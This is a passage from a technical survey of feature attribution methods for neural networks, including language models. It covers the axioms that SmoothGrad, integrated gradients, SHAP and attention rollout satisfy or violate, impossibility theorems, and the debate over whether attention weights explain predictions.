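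Using more noisy copies of the input would not bring the score closer to 1. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024) show in *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* that SmoothGrad estimates the gradient of a blurred function, whose value at each point is the average of the original function over noisy neighbours. The estimate is unbiased, and with more copies it converges to the slope of the blurred function, which is 0.023 here. Doubling the noise changes the blurred function and raises its slope to 0.16.

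This result also determines which axioms SmoothGrad satisfies. Blurring preserves sums of functions, does not make a function depend on a feature it ignored, and keeps two symmetric features symmetric if both get the same amount of noise. SmoothGrad times the input therefore satisfies linearity, dummy, symmetry and implementation invariance, exactly in the limit of infinitely many noisy copies and approximately with a finite number. It fails sensitivity even in the limit. For (x − 2)² with baseline 0 and input 2, the output falls from 4 to 0, but the slopes at the noisy copies are symmetric around zero, so they average to zero and x gets zero attribution.

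### Two networks that compute the same function

Attention rollout depends on how a network computes its output, as a small example shows. Suppose a classifier with a single attention layer reads two words and an end marker. The first word's embedding holds a number a, the second word's holds a number b in a different coordinate, and the attention weights depend only on position. The classifier computes its output from what the attention layer adds at the end marker.

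Network A gives a, b and the marker attention weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Its learned matrix multiplies a by 5/3 and b by 5, and ignores the marker, so the output is 0.6 × (5/3)a + 0.2 × 5b = a + b. Network B uses the weights 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, multiplies a by 5 and b by 5/3, and also computes a + b. After averaging with the identity matrix, rollout gives (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) for network A and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) for network B. Rollout therefore ranks the two words in opposite orders, even though the networks produce the same output for every input. With a baseline of zero, the other four methods give (a, b, 0) for both networks.

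Rollout violates four more axioms in this example. When a = b, the two words should get the same score, but they don't. The marker gets the highest score although the output does not depend on it. The scores add up to 1 whatever a and b are, and doubling the target does not change them. Rollout does satisfy sensitivity, but only because softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero, so every word that can influence the answer gets a positive score.

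| Axiom | Gradient × input | SmoothGrad × input | IG | SHAP, fixed baseline | Attention rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | No: 0 instead of 1 on f | No: 0.05 instead of 1 on f | Yes: slopes along a path integrate to the total change | Yes: in each order, the steps add up to the total change | No: the sum is always 1 |
| Sensitivity | No: 0 on f | No: 0 on (x − 2)² | Yes: unchanged features score 0, so the other gets the total | Yes: same reason | Yes, trivially |
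| Implementation invariance | Yes: slopes depend only on the function | Yes, in the limit | Yes: uses only slopes | Yes: uses only outputs | No: networks A and B |
| Dummy | Yes: the slope is 0 | Yes: every slope is 0 | Yes: every slope is 0 | Yes: adding the feature changes nothing | No: the marker gets 0.6 |
| Linearity | Yes: slopes of sums add | Yes, in the limit | Yes: integrals add too | Yes: differences in output add | No: doubling the target changes nothing |
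| Symmetry | Yes: equal slopes, equal values | Yes, in the limit | Yes: the two features stay equal along the line | Yes: each order has a mirror image | No: 0.3 and 0.1 when a = b |

In *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) argue that attention weights cannot be Shapley values unless every word gets equal attention, and that the same proof covers rollout. A related method, attention flow, treats attention weights as pipe capacities and computes the largest possible flow through the pipes. They prove that attention flow does produce Shapley values for the words of one layer, and take this as a reason to use it.

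The second result shows only that attention flow satisfies Shapley's axioms when the payoff being divided is the total flow, which need not have anything to do with the logit. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky compute the flow only once, with all words present, so the payoff of a set of words is just the sum of their individual flows. Any list of numbers is a list of Shapley values for a payoff defined that way.

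### Do the axioms single out one method?

IG and SHAP with a fixed baseline both pass all six tests. Both follow paths from the baseline to the input and credit each feature with the change in output that its own movement causes. IG uses the straight line, while SHAP averages over all the paths that switch features on one at a time. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes how to get from SHAP to IG by dividing each feature's movement into many small steps and computing Shapley values with each step as a separate player. As the steps get smaller, the results approach IG, provided the function is smooth.

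In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues made two uniqueness claims. The first, that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance, came from a theorem Eric Friedman published in 2004 about sharing the cost of a project. Friedman assumed that the cost is zero when nobody demands anything, has a continuous derivative, and never falls when a demand rises, and that no participant's share is negative. Under these conditions, a method satisfies completeness, linearity and dummy exactly when it is an average over monotone paths, on which no feature moves backwards.

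Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the theorem does not carry over to neural networks. A word can lower a network's output, so scores must be allowed to be negative, and this permits methods that Friedman's conditions exclude. One such method scores the product x₁x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), along a path that raises x₁, raises x₂, lowers x₁, lowers x₂, and then raises x₁ and x₂ again, in that order. The score of x₁ is 0 − 1 + 0 = −1 and the score of x₂ is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. This method satisfies all four axioms but gives x₁ a negative score, even though raising x₁ never lowers the output.

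They repair this by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which says that if moving features from the baseline towards the input never lowers the output, no score is negative. With it, averages over monotone paths are again the only methods that satisfy the axioms, at least for functions with continuous derivatives. The proof adds a linear function steep enough to make the network's output non-decreasing, applies Friedman's theorem, and then subtracts the linear part. For networks with ReLUs the result needs a further condition, because a path may run along a kink. For example, IG does not exist for max(x₁, x₂) between (0, 0) and (1, 1), because the derivatives are undefined at every point of that line.

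The second claim was that IG is the only path method that satisfies symmetry. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) refuted it. The axiom applies only when two features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, so a method can take the straight line in those cases and any other path in the rest. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), where IG gives x₁ all the credit, such a method could raise x₁ first and then x₂, which would give x₂ all the credit without violating symmetry.

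Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, put the uniqueness of IG on firmer ground. They prove that IG is the only method to meet each of these sets of conditions:

- It follows a single monotone path and satisfies symmetry and affine scale invariance, which means that changing a feature's units or zero point, as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, leaves the scores unchanged. This forces the path to have the same shape for all inputs, which rules out Lerma and Lucas's method.
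- It satisfies linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity and proportionality. Proportionality says that if the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the scores are proportional to the features' values.
- It satisfies completeness, dummy, linearity and symmetric monotonicity. The last of these says that if one feature's slope is at least as large as another's everywhere between baseline and input, its score per unit of movement is at least as large too. Networks with ReLUs need a slightly stronger version.
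- It divides a product of powers in proportion to the exponents, and its scores for polynomial approximations of a function converge to its scores for the function itself.

Each set of axioms contains a condition that someone who prefers SHAP could reasonably reject. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), Sundararajan and Najmi calculate that IG gives x₁ 180 and x₂ 36, the 5:1 ratio that proportionality requires, while SHAP gives them 170 and 46. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, IG gives x₁ a hundred times as much as x₂, while SHAP gives both the same. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find IG's answer fairer, but setting either variable to zero makes the product zero, which is a reason for equal shares. They also acknowledge that proportionality makes more sense for investors who all put in money than for model inputs. In a language model, the features are embedding coordinates, and it is hard to say what a sum of coordinates from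 different words would measure.

The uniqueness claim for SHAP also had a gap. Lundberg and Lee claim that only Shapley values satisfy local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Local accuracy is completeness, and missingness gives absent features a score of zero. Consistency says that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its score must not fall. They also claim that the symmetry axiom in an earlier theorem by Young is redundant. Sundararajan and Najmi disprove this with the function x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1). Switching the features on in the fixed order x₁, x₂, x₃ and crediting each with the resulting change in output satisfies all three properties, but it gives x₃ all the credit, while the Shapley values are 1/3 each. Restoring the symmetry axiom makes Shapley values unique again.

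### Three versions of SHAP

Even the repaired theorem is about dividing a given payoff v(S), and it does not say what the payoff should be when words are missing. Suppose half of all job applications contain "she" and a woman's first name, and the other half contain "he" and a man's. A hiring model looks only at the name and returns −1 for a woman's name and 1 for a man's. For an application with "she" and a woman's name, the score depends on what stands in for an absent word:

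| Stand-in for an absent word | Score of "she" | Score of the name |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline: "he", a man's name | 0 | −2 |
| Independent sampling from other applications | 0 | −1 |
| Conditional expectation: words that fit those still present | −½ | −½ |

In the conditional version, v(S) is the model's average output over all applications that contain the words in S. The pronoun determines the sex of the name, so adding "she" to an empty text lowers this average from 0 to −1. If the name comes first, adding "she" changes nothing. "She" therefore gets the average of −1 and 0, which is −½. This breaks the dummy axiom, because the model doesn't use the pronoun. Sundararajan and Najmi explain that Shapley's axioms still hold for v. But v depends on the data as well as the model, so a word that the model ignores can still change v.

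The same thing happened in a linear model that predicts the progression of diabetes from ten features. The conditional version gave non-zero scores to the seven features whose coefficients were zero. The conditional version is also unreliable when data are sparse. If no other patient shares any of a patient's exact values, conditioning on any one feature singles that patient out, and all ten features get the same score. Few texts share more than a handful of words in the same positions, so a direct count of matching texts would have this problem almost at once.

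This error cannot occur in a linear model when features are sampled independently. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives a feature's score in that case as its coefficient times its distance from the average, so a feature with a zero coefficient scores zero. It calls this version interventional and the conditional one observational. Independent sampling sets a word without changing the distribution of the others, as an experimenter would, while conditioning also makes the words that usually accompany it more likely. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) therefore treats the choice between them as a causal problem.

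Sundararajan and Najmi also report that the conditional version fails linearity, but in their example they count only y as a feature of one function, only x as a feature of the other, and both as features of the sum. If both count as features of all three functions, the scores add up as linearity requires. Their objection about symmetry holds for both sampling versions. Let two independent features each be 1 or 2, where the first is 2 with probability p and the second is 2 with probability q. For the sum of the two at (2, 2), the scores are 1 − p and 1 − q. These differ when p and q differ, because the rarer value is further from its average.

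The conditional version is unsuitable for an auditor who wants to know whether the hiring model used the pronoun. The other two give the right answer here, but they rely on the model's output for texts that pair "he" with a woman's name, which may be absent from its training data. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) goes further and advises against using Shapley values except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation.

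"SHAP" can refer to either the conditional version, which is Lundberg and Lee's definition, or the independent-sampling version, which is their shortcut. Deep SHAP, one of their faster algorithms, violates implementation invariance because it applies the Shapley formula layer by layer. Sundararajan and Najmi show that for x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), Deep SHAP gives (¼, ¼, ½) if the network multiplies x₁ and x₂ first, but (½, ¼, ¼) if it multiplies x₂ and x₃ first.

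### Layer normalisation

The proofs for IG hold for transformers, but layer normalisation can make the scores hard to compute or nearly empty. This step brings each token's vector to a standard size. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, write its core as

yⱼ = (xⱼ − mean(x)) / √(ε + Var(x))

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In a standard transformer, the mean and variance run over the coordinates of one token's vector.

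Suppose a token's embedding x goes straight into this step and reaches the rest of the network in no other way. Leaving out ε, doubling x doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so y stays the same and so does the target. In general F(αx) = F(x) for every positive α. Differentiating with respect to α at α = 1 gives

Σⱼ xⱼ × ∂F/∂xⱼ = 0

The left-hand side is the token's gradient-times-input score, so every token scores zero, however much it mattered. Ali and colleagues derive the exact version, in which the sum before normalisation equals the sum after normalisation times 1 − Var(x)/(ε + Var(x)). With ε = 0.00001 and a variance of 1, that factor is about one hundred-thousandth.

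IG with a zero baseline needs many points to be accurate when the model normalises its input. Along the path the model receives αx, and normalisation restores nearly the full size once α is slightly above zero. With the same ε and variance, y reaches 95% of its final size at α = 0.01, so almost all of the change in output happens before the first of 100 evenly spaced points. If the target is a linear function of y, 100 points recover only about 11% of the change, and 1,000 points recover 84%. The usual check, which compares the sum of the attributions with the change in output, reveals the error.

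The exact integral is still sound. If all embeddings have the same variance, it gives each token the score it would get from IG applied to the normalised vectors with a zero baseline. Users can avoid the problem by applying IG to the normalised vectors, or by choosing a baseline, such as the mask token, that makes the vector change direction as well as length along the path.

Whether normalisation makes gradient-times-input scores vanish depends on which embedding the code uses. BERT adds word, position and segment embeddings, then normalises the sum before the first layer. Normalising removes almost all the effect of scaling the sum, so gradient-times-input on the sum is close to zero for every token. On the word embedding alone it need not be, because scaling that embedding changes its weight relative to the position embedding. Using the normalised vector also avoids the problem. Ali and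 colleagues use the "positionally encoded embedding vectors" of the first layer, which could mean either the sum or the normalised vector. Many other transformers normalise only the copy of the vector that enters attention or the feed-forward network. The unnormalised embedding also passes through the residual connection, so scaling it can change the output and the scores need not vanish.

Attention causes a milder mismatch. An attention head multiplies the tokens' vectors by weights that also depend on the tokens, and gradient-times-input counts both effects, as it does for x₁x₂, where the two scores add up to twice the output. Ali and colleagues propose treating the attention weights and the denominator of the normalisation as constants when computing the gradient, which restores completeness in those two components. However, the method then no longer satisfies implementation invariance.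 Gradient-times-input gives x² a score of 2x², but writing the function as x × x and treating one factor as a constant gives a score of x².

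## What satisfying the axioms does not guarantee

IG and SHAP with a fixed baseline satisfy all six axioms, but none of the axioms concerns how the output would respond if the input changed, which is what many users want to learn from a score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that completeness and linearity do not provide this information. Someone who sees only the scores, and knows only that the model comes from a rich class, can do no better than guess how the output would respond.

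### The user's question as a hypothesis test

Suppose a loan applicant wants to know whether a slightly higher credit score would raise or lower a model's output. Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis test, where the null hypothesis is that the output rises and the alternative is that it falls. The applicant uses some rule to turn the attribution scores into a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis.

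A good rule has high specificity, the probability that it keeps the null hypothesis when the output rises, and high sensitivity, the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when the output falls. Both probabilities are for the worst case among all models the applicant considers possible. An applicant who ignores the scores and rejects with probability τ gets a specificity of 1 − τ and a sensitivity of τ, which add up to 1. The theorem is that no rule gets a higher sum when the method is complete and linear.

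It has two conditions:

- The baseline lies outside the interval the question is about. If it is a distribution, some of it must lie outside.
- The model class is rich enough. It has to contain functions that behave in the way being tested inside the interval and follow straight lines outside it. Neural networks with ReLUs can represent any continuous function made of straight pieces if they are large enough.

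The theorem assumes only a weak form of linearity. If a model is a sum of functions that each depend on a single feature, each feature must get the score it would get from its own function alone. The proof covers SHAP with a fixed baseline or independent sampling, but not conditional SHAP.

### Two functions with the same score

A single feature is enough to see why the theorem holds. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 3, and suppose the user wants to know what happens between 2 and 4. Compare these functions:

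rising(x) = x

falling(x) = 2x up to x = 2, and 6 − x above that

| x | 0 (baseline) | 2 | 3 (input) | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rising(x) | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| falling(x) | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

With only one feature, completeness fixes the score at f(3) − f(0), which is 3 for both functions. But moving the feature from 3 to 4 raises one output by 1 and lowers the other by 1. If the user's rule rejects "rising" with probability h when the score is 3, it does so for both functions, so its specificity is at most 1 − h and its sensitivity at most h.

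The general proof does the same for any behaviour and any score. It keeps the function fixed near the input and changes the slope outside the interval until the output at the baseline gives the desired score. For example, a function that equals 3 − x/2 below 2 and x above it has the value 3 at both the baseline 0 and the input 3. Its score is therefore zero, although the output rises as fast as x does around the input. For several features, the proof adds together one such function per feature.

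Researchers read zero scores as a lack of influence. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a cancer-trial study that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio, a measure of patients' survival.

The theorem assumes features that vary continuously, as embedding coordinates do, but people edit texts by removing or replacing whole words. The proof's construction fails for a word that is either present or absent. If a model's output is a sum of functions that each depend on one word, completeness and linearity ensure that each word's score equals the effect of removing it.

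The problem returns when words interact, at least for IG and SHAP. For "not good", the earlier classifier, g − 2ng, and a classifier that computes −n both return −1. Both methods give "not" a score of −1 and "good" a score of 0 for each classifier. Yet cutting "good" raises the first classifier's output to 0 and leaves the second's unchanged. An editor cannot tell from the scores which of the two classifiers is in use.

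### How often the scores mislead

The theorem concerns the worst case, so one pair of functions is enough to prove it, and trained networks might rarely resemble that pair. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied an average case, using functions of the form axⁿ − x with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, and explained the output at x = 1. They state that the score and the slope have opposite signs at least a quarter of the time if the baseline average of xⁿ is between ½ and 1.

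This also requires the baseline average of x to be zero, which the proof assumes. With n = 2 and a baseline that is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability, the signs disagree for about 31% of the functions. With a baseline fixed at 0.8, which meets the originally stated condition but not the zero-average one, the signs disagree for only about 2%. A baseline close to the input makes the score resemble the local slope.

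The experiments used ten networks trained on each of five tabular and three image datasets. Each test moved one feature by up to 10% of its range, to check whether the scores predicted which way the output moved and whether they identified the features it responded to most. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The experiments did not include language models, and single pixels are a poor analogue of words, so the results are only weak evidence about language models.

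### Ways around the theorem

A user who states the task precisely can choose a method that suits it. For a small enough change in one feature, the gradient, which is 1 for the rising function and −1 for the falling one, gives the right answer. How small the change must be depends on how sharply the function curves nearby, which the gradient at the input does not measure.

The most direct way to learn how a model responds to a change is to make the change and run the model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that random trials work for continuous features if the output cannot change faster than some known rate, because a large response then cannot be confined to an interval so small that the trials would miss it. For example, if ten pixels form a watermark on an X-ray and the model's output changes no faster than its input, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect whether a 5% change in those pixels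 can move the output by more than 1%, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

Testing an edit to text can take little computation. Replacing "she" with "he" in one job application and running the model once more gives the exact effect of that edit.

Some assumptions about the model can also help. If the model is linear, a feature's exact slope can be calculated from its score and its distance from the baseline. But a limit on how fast the output changes is not enough to make IG and SHAP reliable, as Bilodeau and colleagues point out. Both functions in the example satisfy such a limit, since neither has a slope steeper than 2.

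Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask more generally when an explanation narrows down what the model could be. They compare all the functions that agree with the known output to the subset that also agrees with the explanation. They call an explanation informative if the subset has a lower Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a set of functions can fit random labels.

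The output and gradient at a single input fully determine a linear function. If the function may deviate even slightly from a straight line, the gradient is no longer informative, because a tiny but steep ripple can produce any slope at the input. The gradient becomes informative again if both slopes and curvature are known to be low. Similarly, SHAP scores are uninformative for decision trees in general but informative for shallow ones. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers disclose such properties of their models, or guarantee that an explanation holds throughout a region around the input.

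Their criterion is stricter than many users need, because it measures knowledge of the whole function and an auditor may have only one question about it. An auditor who wants to know what the model does with "he" in place of "she" can find out by running it on that one input. That run is also uninformative in their sense if all one knows is that the model is a bounded differentiable function, because a single value hardly restricts the function elsewhere.

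All these theorems concern what someone can infer from the scores without further access to the model. An engineer who can run a particular language model can measure how well IG or SHAP predicts the effects of the edits she cares about, and may find that the predictions are better than guessing.

### Attribution as local approximation

The example functions also help explain why methods disagree. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that many attribution methods fit a linear function to the model, but over different sets of altered inputs, called neighbourhoods. Each method picks the linear function that minimises the expected error over its neighbourhood. Some methods measure the error in the outputs, and others measure the error in the slopes. The last column of the table gives the resulting line for falling(x) at the input 3, shifted where necessary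 to pass through the actual output.

| Method | Neighbourhood | What the fit matches | Line for falling(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | Input plus normally distributed noise | Slopes | 6 − x, if the noise is small |
| Gradient-times-input | Input scaled by a factor just below 1 | Slopes | 6 − x |
| IG | Input scaled by a factor between 0 and 1 | Slopes | x |
| SHAP | Subsets of the features, with Shapley weights | Outputs | x |

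The line 6 − x matches the output exactly between x = 2 and x = 4, but gives 6 at the baseline, where the output is 0. The line x matches the output at the baseline and at the input, but gives 4 at x = 4, where the output is 2. Attention rollout is not in the table because it does not approximate any output.

Han and colleagues generalise this in their "no-free-lunch" theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any linear function can achieve over all possible inputs. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another in which its worst error is at least d. This is because every linear function is off by at least d at some input, and one can choose a neighbourhood that includes that input. The theorem does not show that this neighbourhood matters in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues' result is more damaging for IG and SHAP because it shows that they can fail close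 to the actual input.

The view also implies that a test that alters inputs in the way a method assumes will tend to favour that method, as with Sequential IG and the masking tests. Han and colleagues trained a network to predict life expectancy from 20 facts about a country, then altered the features that each method ranked lowest. SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best when they added noise to those features, while IG, SHAP and gradient-times-input did best when they set them to zero.

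Han and colleagues recommend methods that recover the model's weights when the model is linear, and conclude that none of the eight they study suits discrete inputs with many possible values. Words are inputs of this kind. SHAP compares "good" only with the stand-in that replaces it, so its score may not show the effect of using "decent" instead. SmoothGrad and integrated gradients rely on embeddings, most of which don't correspond to any word. An editor choosing between replacements needs a neighbourhood made of actual replacements, and none of these methods uses one by default.

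### High scores for words that make no difference

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, credit Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) with showing that SHAP can rank features wrongly when each feature is either true or false. The argument uses a logical definition of relevance. If the features are words, a set of words is sufficient when keeping them guarantees the output, whichever other words are present. A word is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any word is removed.

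Suppose a company's model assigns priorities to messages. Any message with "refund" gets priority 1, a message with "urgent" but not "refund" gets 2, and all others get 0. In the message "urgent refund", the word "refund" is sufficient alone, so "urgent" is irrelevant. SHAP nevertheless gives "urgent" all the credit:

- If "refund" joins first, it adds 1 and "urgent" adds 0.
- If "urgent" joins first, it adds 2 and "refund" then takes away 1.

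On average, "refund" scores 0 and "urgent" scores 1. The dummy axiom does not prevent this, because it applies only to words that never affect the model's output, and "urgent" affects its output on other messages.

Even when a model outputs only 0 and 1, SHAP can give an irrelevant word a nonzero score and a relevant word a score of zero. Suppose a text consists of the words "a", "b" and "c", and the model returns 1 for the full text, the empty text, "a" alone, and "a" with "c", but 0 for every other combination. For the full text, keeping "a" and "c" guarantees an output of 1 with or without "b", and "b" is irrelevant. The SHAP scores are ½ for "a", −½ for "b" and 0 for "c".

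SHAP scores divide the difference between the actual output and the baseline output among the words, without identifying which words are sufficient to produce the output. Adding "urgent" to an empty message does change the output, so it is reasonable for the formula to give that word a share. But a high score doesn't justify the common reading that "this word decided the case".

One can also keep Shapley's formula and change the payoff v(S) to 1 if the words in S are sufficient and 0 otherwise. Adding an irrelevant word never makes an insufficient set sufficient, so irrelevant words always score zero. In the message example, "refund" now gets 1 and "urgent" gets 0.

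This repair is hard to use with a language model. Deleting almost any word changes a logit slightly, so if the output has to stay exactly the same, nearly every word counts as relevant. One would have to choose a tolerance or check only whether the top token stays the same. Even then, checking one set of words in a long text means running the model on every combination of the other words.

### Rebuilding attribution without completeness

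*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) argues that the axioms themselves are too restrictive. It proves that for smooth functions, any method that satisfies completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom stays close to the gradient multiplied by the distance from the baseline. The possible gap grows with the function's curvature and the number of features, so the bound constrains attributions very little for a long prompt, which has hundreds of thousands of embedding coordinates.

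The theorem also assumes that if two models differ only slightly in their outputs, their scores differ only slightly. SHAP with a fixed baseline meets this condition, but IG does not. Consider

f(x, y) = 0.01 × sin(10,000 × (x − y))

with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The output never leaves the range from −0.01 to 0.01, so the function is almost the same as zero. Along IG's path x equals y, where the slopes are 100 and −100, and these are also the scores. They add up to 0, as completeness requires. Completeness restricts the total but allows individual scores of any size.

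Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep linearity and this continuity condition, and drop the other axioms. They first choose scores for the simplest models, which return 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. Any continuous model is approximately a weighted sum of these models, so linearity then determines its scores. In their two-feature example, a feature's score is the model's average output when that feature keeps its value and the other varies uniformly between 0 and 1.

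This rule gives "good" a score of −½ for the classifier −n, which ignores "good". If the model always returns 5, the rule gives both features a score of 5. Other choices for the boxes lead to other methods, so the disagreement is now about the starting scores instead of the axioms. Giving up completeness also does not solve the problem of local behaviour. With one feature, the same rule returns the model's output, which is 3 for both rising(x) and falling(x). The framework also allows the score f(4) − f(3), which distinguishes the two, but this is just a direct query to the model.

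The framework can be applied to one fixed language model if the embedding coordinates are limited to a bounded range. But averaging uniformly over that range would evaluate the model almost entirely at embeddings that don't correspond to any text.

### Rankings that change with retraining

Caraker and colleagues ask whether a ranking of features stays the same when a model is retrained. They want the ranking to be faithful to each model's scores, stable across models, and complete, meaning that it ranks every pair of features. This sense of completeness is unrelated to the completeness axiom. They assume that for any two correlated features, the first scores higher in one possible model and the second scores higher in another, so no single ranking of the pair can agree with both models. They also mistakenly say Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no method can satisfy both the completeness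 axiom and linearity, although IG and SHAP do.

Their experiments suggest when the assumption matters. In a breast tumour dataset, two size measurements with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in 48% of comparisons between retrained models. In a consumer loan dataset, three correlated pairs never swapped, because one feature in each pair was clearly more important.

The theorem does not restrict explanations of a single fixed language model, because a ranking by that model's own scores is faithful and need not agree with any other model's ranking. It matters when generalising across models, for example from one version to the next. Caraker and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small model from 2019, five times with different random seeds and ranked words by the attention they received. The order was unstable for 14.5% of adjacent word pairs, including "not" and "bad". The researchers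 call this evidence preliminary, and it concerns raw attention weights, not SHAP scores.

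## Experiments that replace attention weights

Attention weights look like attribution scores, and in 2019 researchers began to test them by changing the weights inside trained classifiers and watching the output. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) found that very different weights often left the prediction almost unchanged. *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) replied that this finding does not support the claim in the first paper's title. The papers agree on more than their titles suggest, and part of the remaining dispute is about what "explanation" means.

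### One attention layer on a recurrent network

The classifiers in this dispute are not transformers. Most use a BiLSTM (bidirectional long short-term memory), a recurrent network that reads the text word by word in both directions and produces a vector, the hidden state, for each position. The network carries information along as it reads, so the hidden state at "waste" can contain information about every other word in a review. A single attention layer then gives each position t a weight αₜ and adds up the hidden states hₜ in proportion. With two classes, the rest of the model is a linear layer θ and the function σ, which turns a logit into a probability:

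output = σ(θ · Σₜ αₜhₜ) = σ(Σₜ αₜsₜ), where sₜ = θ · hₜ

Here sₜ is the logit the model would return if position t received all the attention (leaving out a constant). The actual logit is a weighted average of these numbers. If sₜ is −4.6 at every position, the output is 0.01 whatever the attention weights are.

### Correlation, shuffling and search

Jain and Wallace assume that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. If different weights led to the same prediction, a heat map of those weights would explain it equally well. Wiegreffe and Pinter call these two requirements consistency and exclusivity.

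To test consistency, Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention and compared this ranking with rankings by gradients and by leave-one-out scores. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. On IMDb film reviews, attention in the BiLSTM had an average τ of 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with leave-one-out scores. A τ of 0.37 means that two rankings agree on the order of about 69% of word pairs, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. Across the other tasks, the correlation with gradients ranged from 0.08, for telling hockey posts from baseball posts, to 0.47, for hospital records of patients without diabetes. Gradients and leave-one-out scores generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention.

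Their gradient score is the absolute value of gradient-times-input, but they held the attention weights constant while differentiating, so the score leaves out any effect a word has by changing those weights.

Replacing the BiLSTM with a simple encoder that processes each word separately raised the correlation between attention weights and gradients on IMDb to 0.65. Some of this agreement follows from how the gradient score is computed. If each hidden state depends only on its own word and the attention weights are held constant, the gradient score of word t is αₜ multiplied by a factor for that word. Leave-one-out does not hold the weights constant, but its correlation with attention was also higher with the simple encoder, by about 0.375 on average. This suggests that the BiLSTM's mixing of information across words is a large part of why attention correlates poorly with the other scores.

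To test exclusivity, Jain and Wallace first randomly shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times without changing the hidden states. When one word holds most of the weight, a shuffle nearly always moves that weight to another word, yet for many such texts the median change in the output was small. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the output within 0.01 of its original value (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights on entirely different words. For many texts, the search found weights with a divergence close to that maximum. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the substitutes emphasised "was", but the output was 0.01 with both.

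The tolerance of 0.01 is loose when the model's output is close to 0 or 1. If the original output is 0.01, any new output below 0.02 is within the tolerance, so any attention weights that give an average logit below about −3.9 pass. The search could put all the weight on any word whose hidden state alone would give a probability above 98% that the review is negative. In a BiLSTM, many hidden states may meet this condition, including the one at "was".

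Records of patients with diabetes were an exception. Shuffling the attention weights changed the output a lot, and the search found only weights similar to the originals, probably because a few words, such as the name of the disease, largely determine the output.

Jain and Wallace concede several limits:

- Gradients and leave-one-out scores are not the truth about importance, and how strongly attention should correlate with them is a subjective question.
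- Many irrelevant words may add noise to Kendall's τ. Attention might agree well with the other measures on just the few most important words.
- The model's own attention layer might be very unlikely to produce the substitute weights.
- A prediction may have several plausible explanations.
- They tested only a few kinds of attention, mostly on recurrent networks, and no tasks such as translation.

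They reply that noise should also have lowered the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out scores, which stayed high. The choice of measure still matters a great deal. In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) used Pearson's correlation, which depends on the sizes of the scores and therefore mostly on the words with large ones. For a similar model on IMDb, they found a correlation of 0.80 between attention and gradients. They computed the gradients slightly differently, so this figure is not strictly comparable with the τ of 0.37. But a user who looks only at the darkest words on a heat map may find more agreement than that τ suggests.

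### "An explanation", not "the explanation"

Wiegreffe and Pinter object that attention weights depend on the rest of the model, because training adjusts all the layers together. Jain and Wallace detached the weights from the model and chose new ones for each text separately, so they did not show that any trained model would produce the substitutes.

This objection refutes one of Jain and Wallace's conclusions but not another. A heat map that emphasises "was" is not an equally good explanation of the prediction, because the model never gave "was" that weight. But the experiment still shows what this particular model would have done with other weights. If the output stays at 0.01 whichever words get the attention, the model would have made the same prediction without attending to "waste".

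Their other objection is that people offer attention as *an* explanation, so a second explanation does not refute the first. Film reviews in this dataset average 179 words, so about 179 weights combine into a single number, and many combinations will give the same result. In the question-answering examples, the substitute weights often moved to another occurrence of the correct word. The same issue arose with the review that called a film "dull and tedious", because either adjective was enough on its own.

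### Four tests of attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter propose four tests of their own, which they ran on the two-class tasks.

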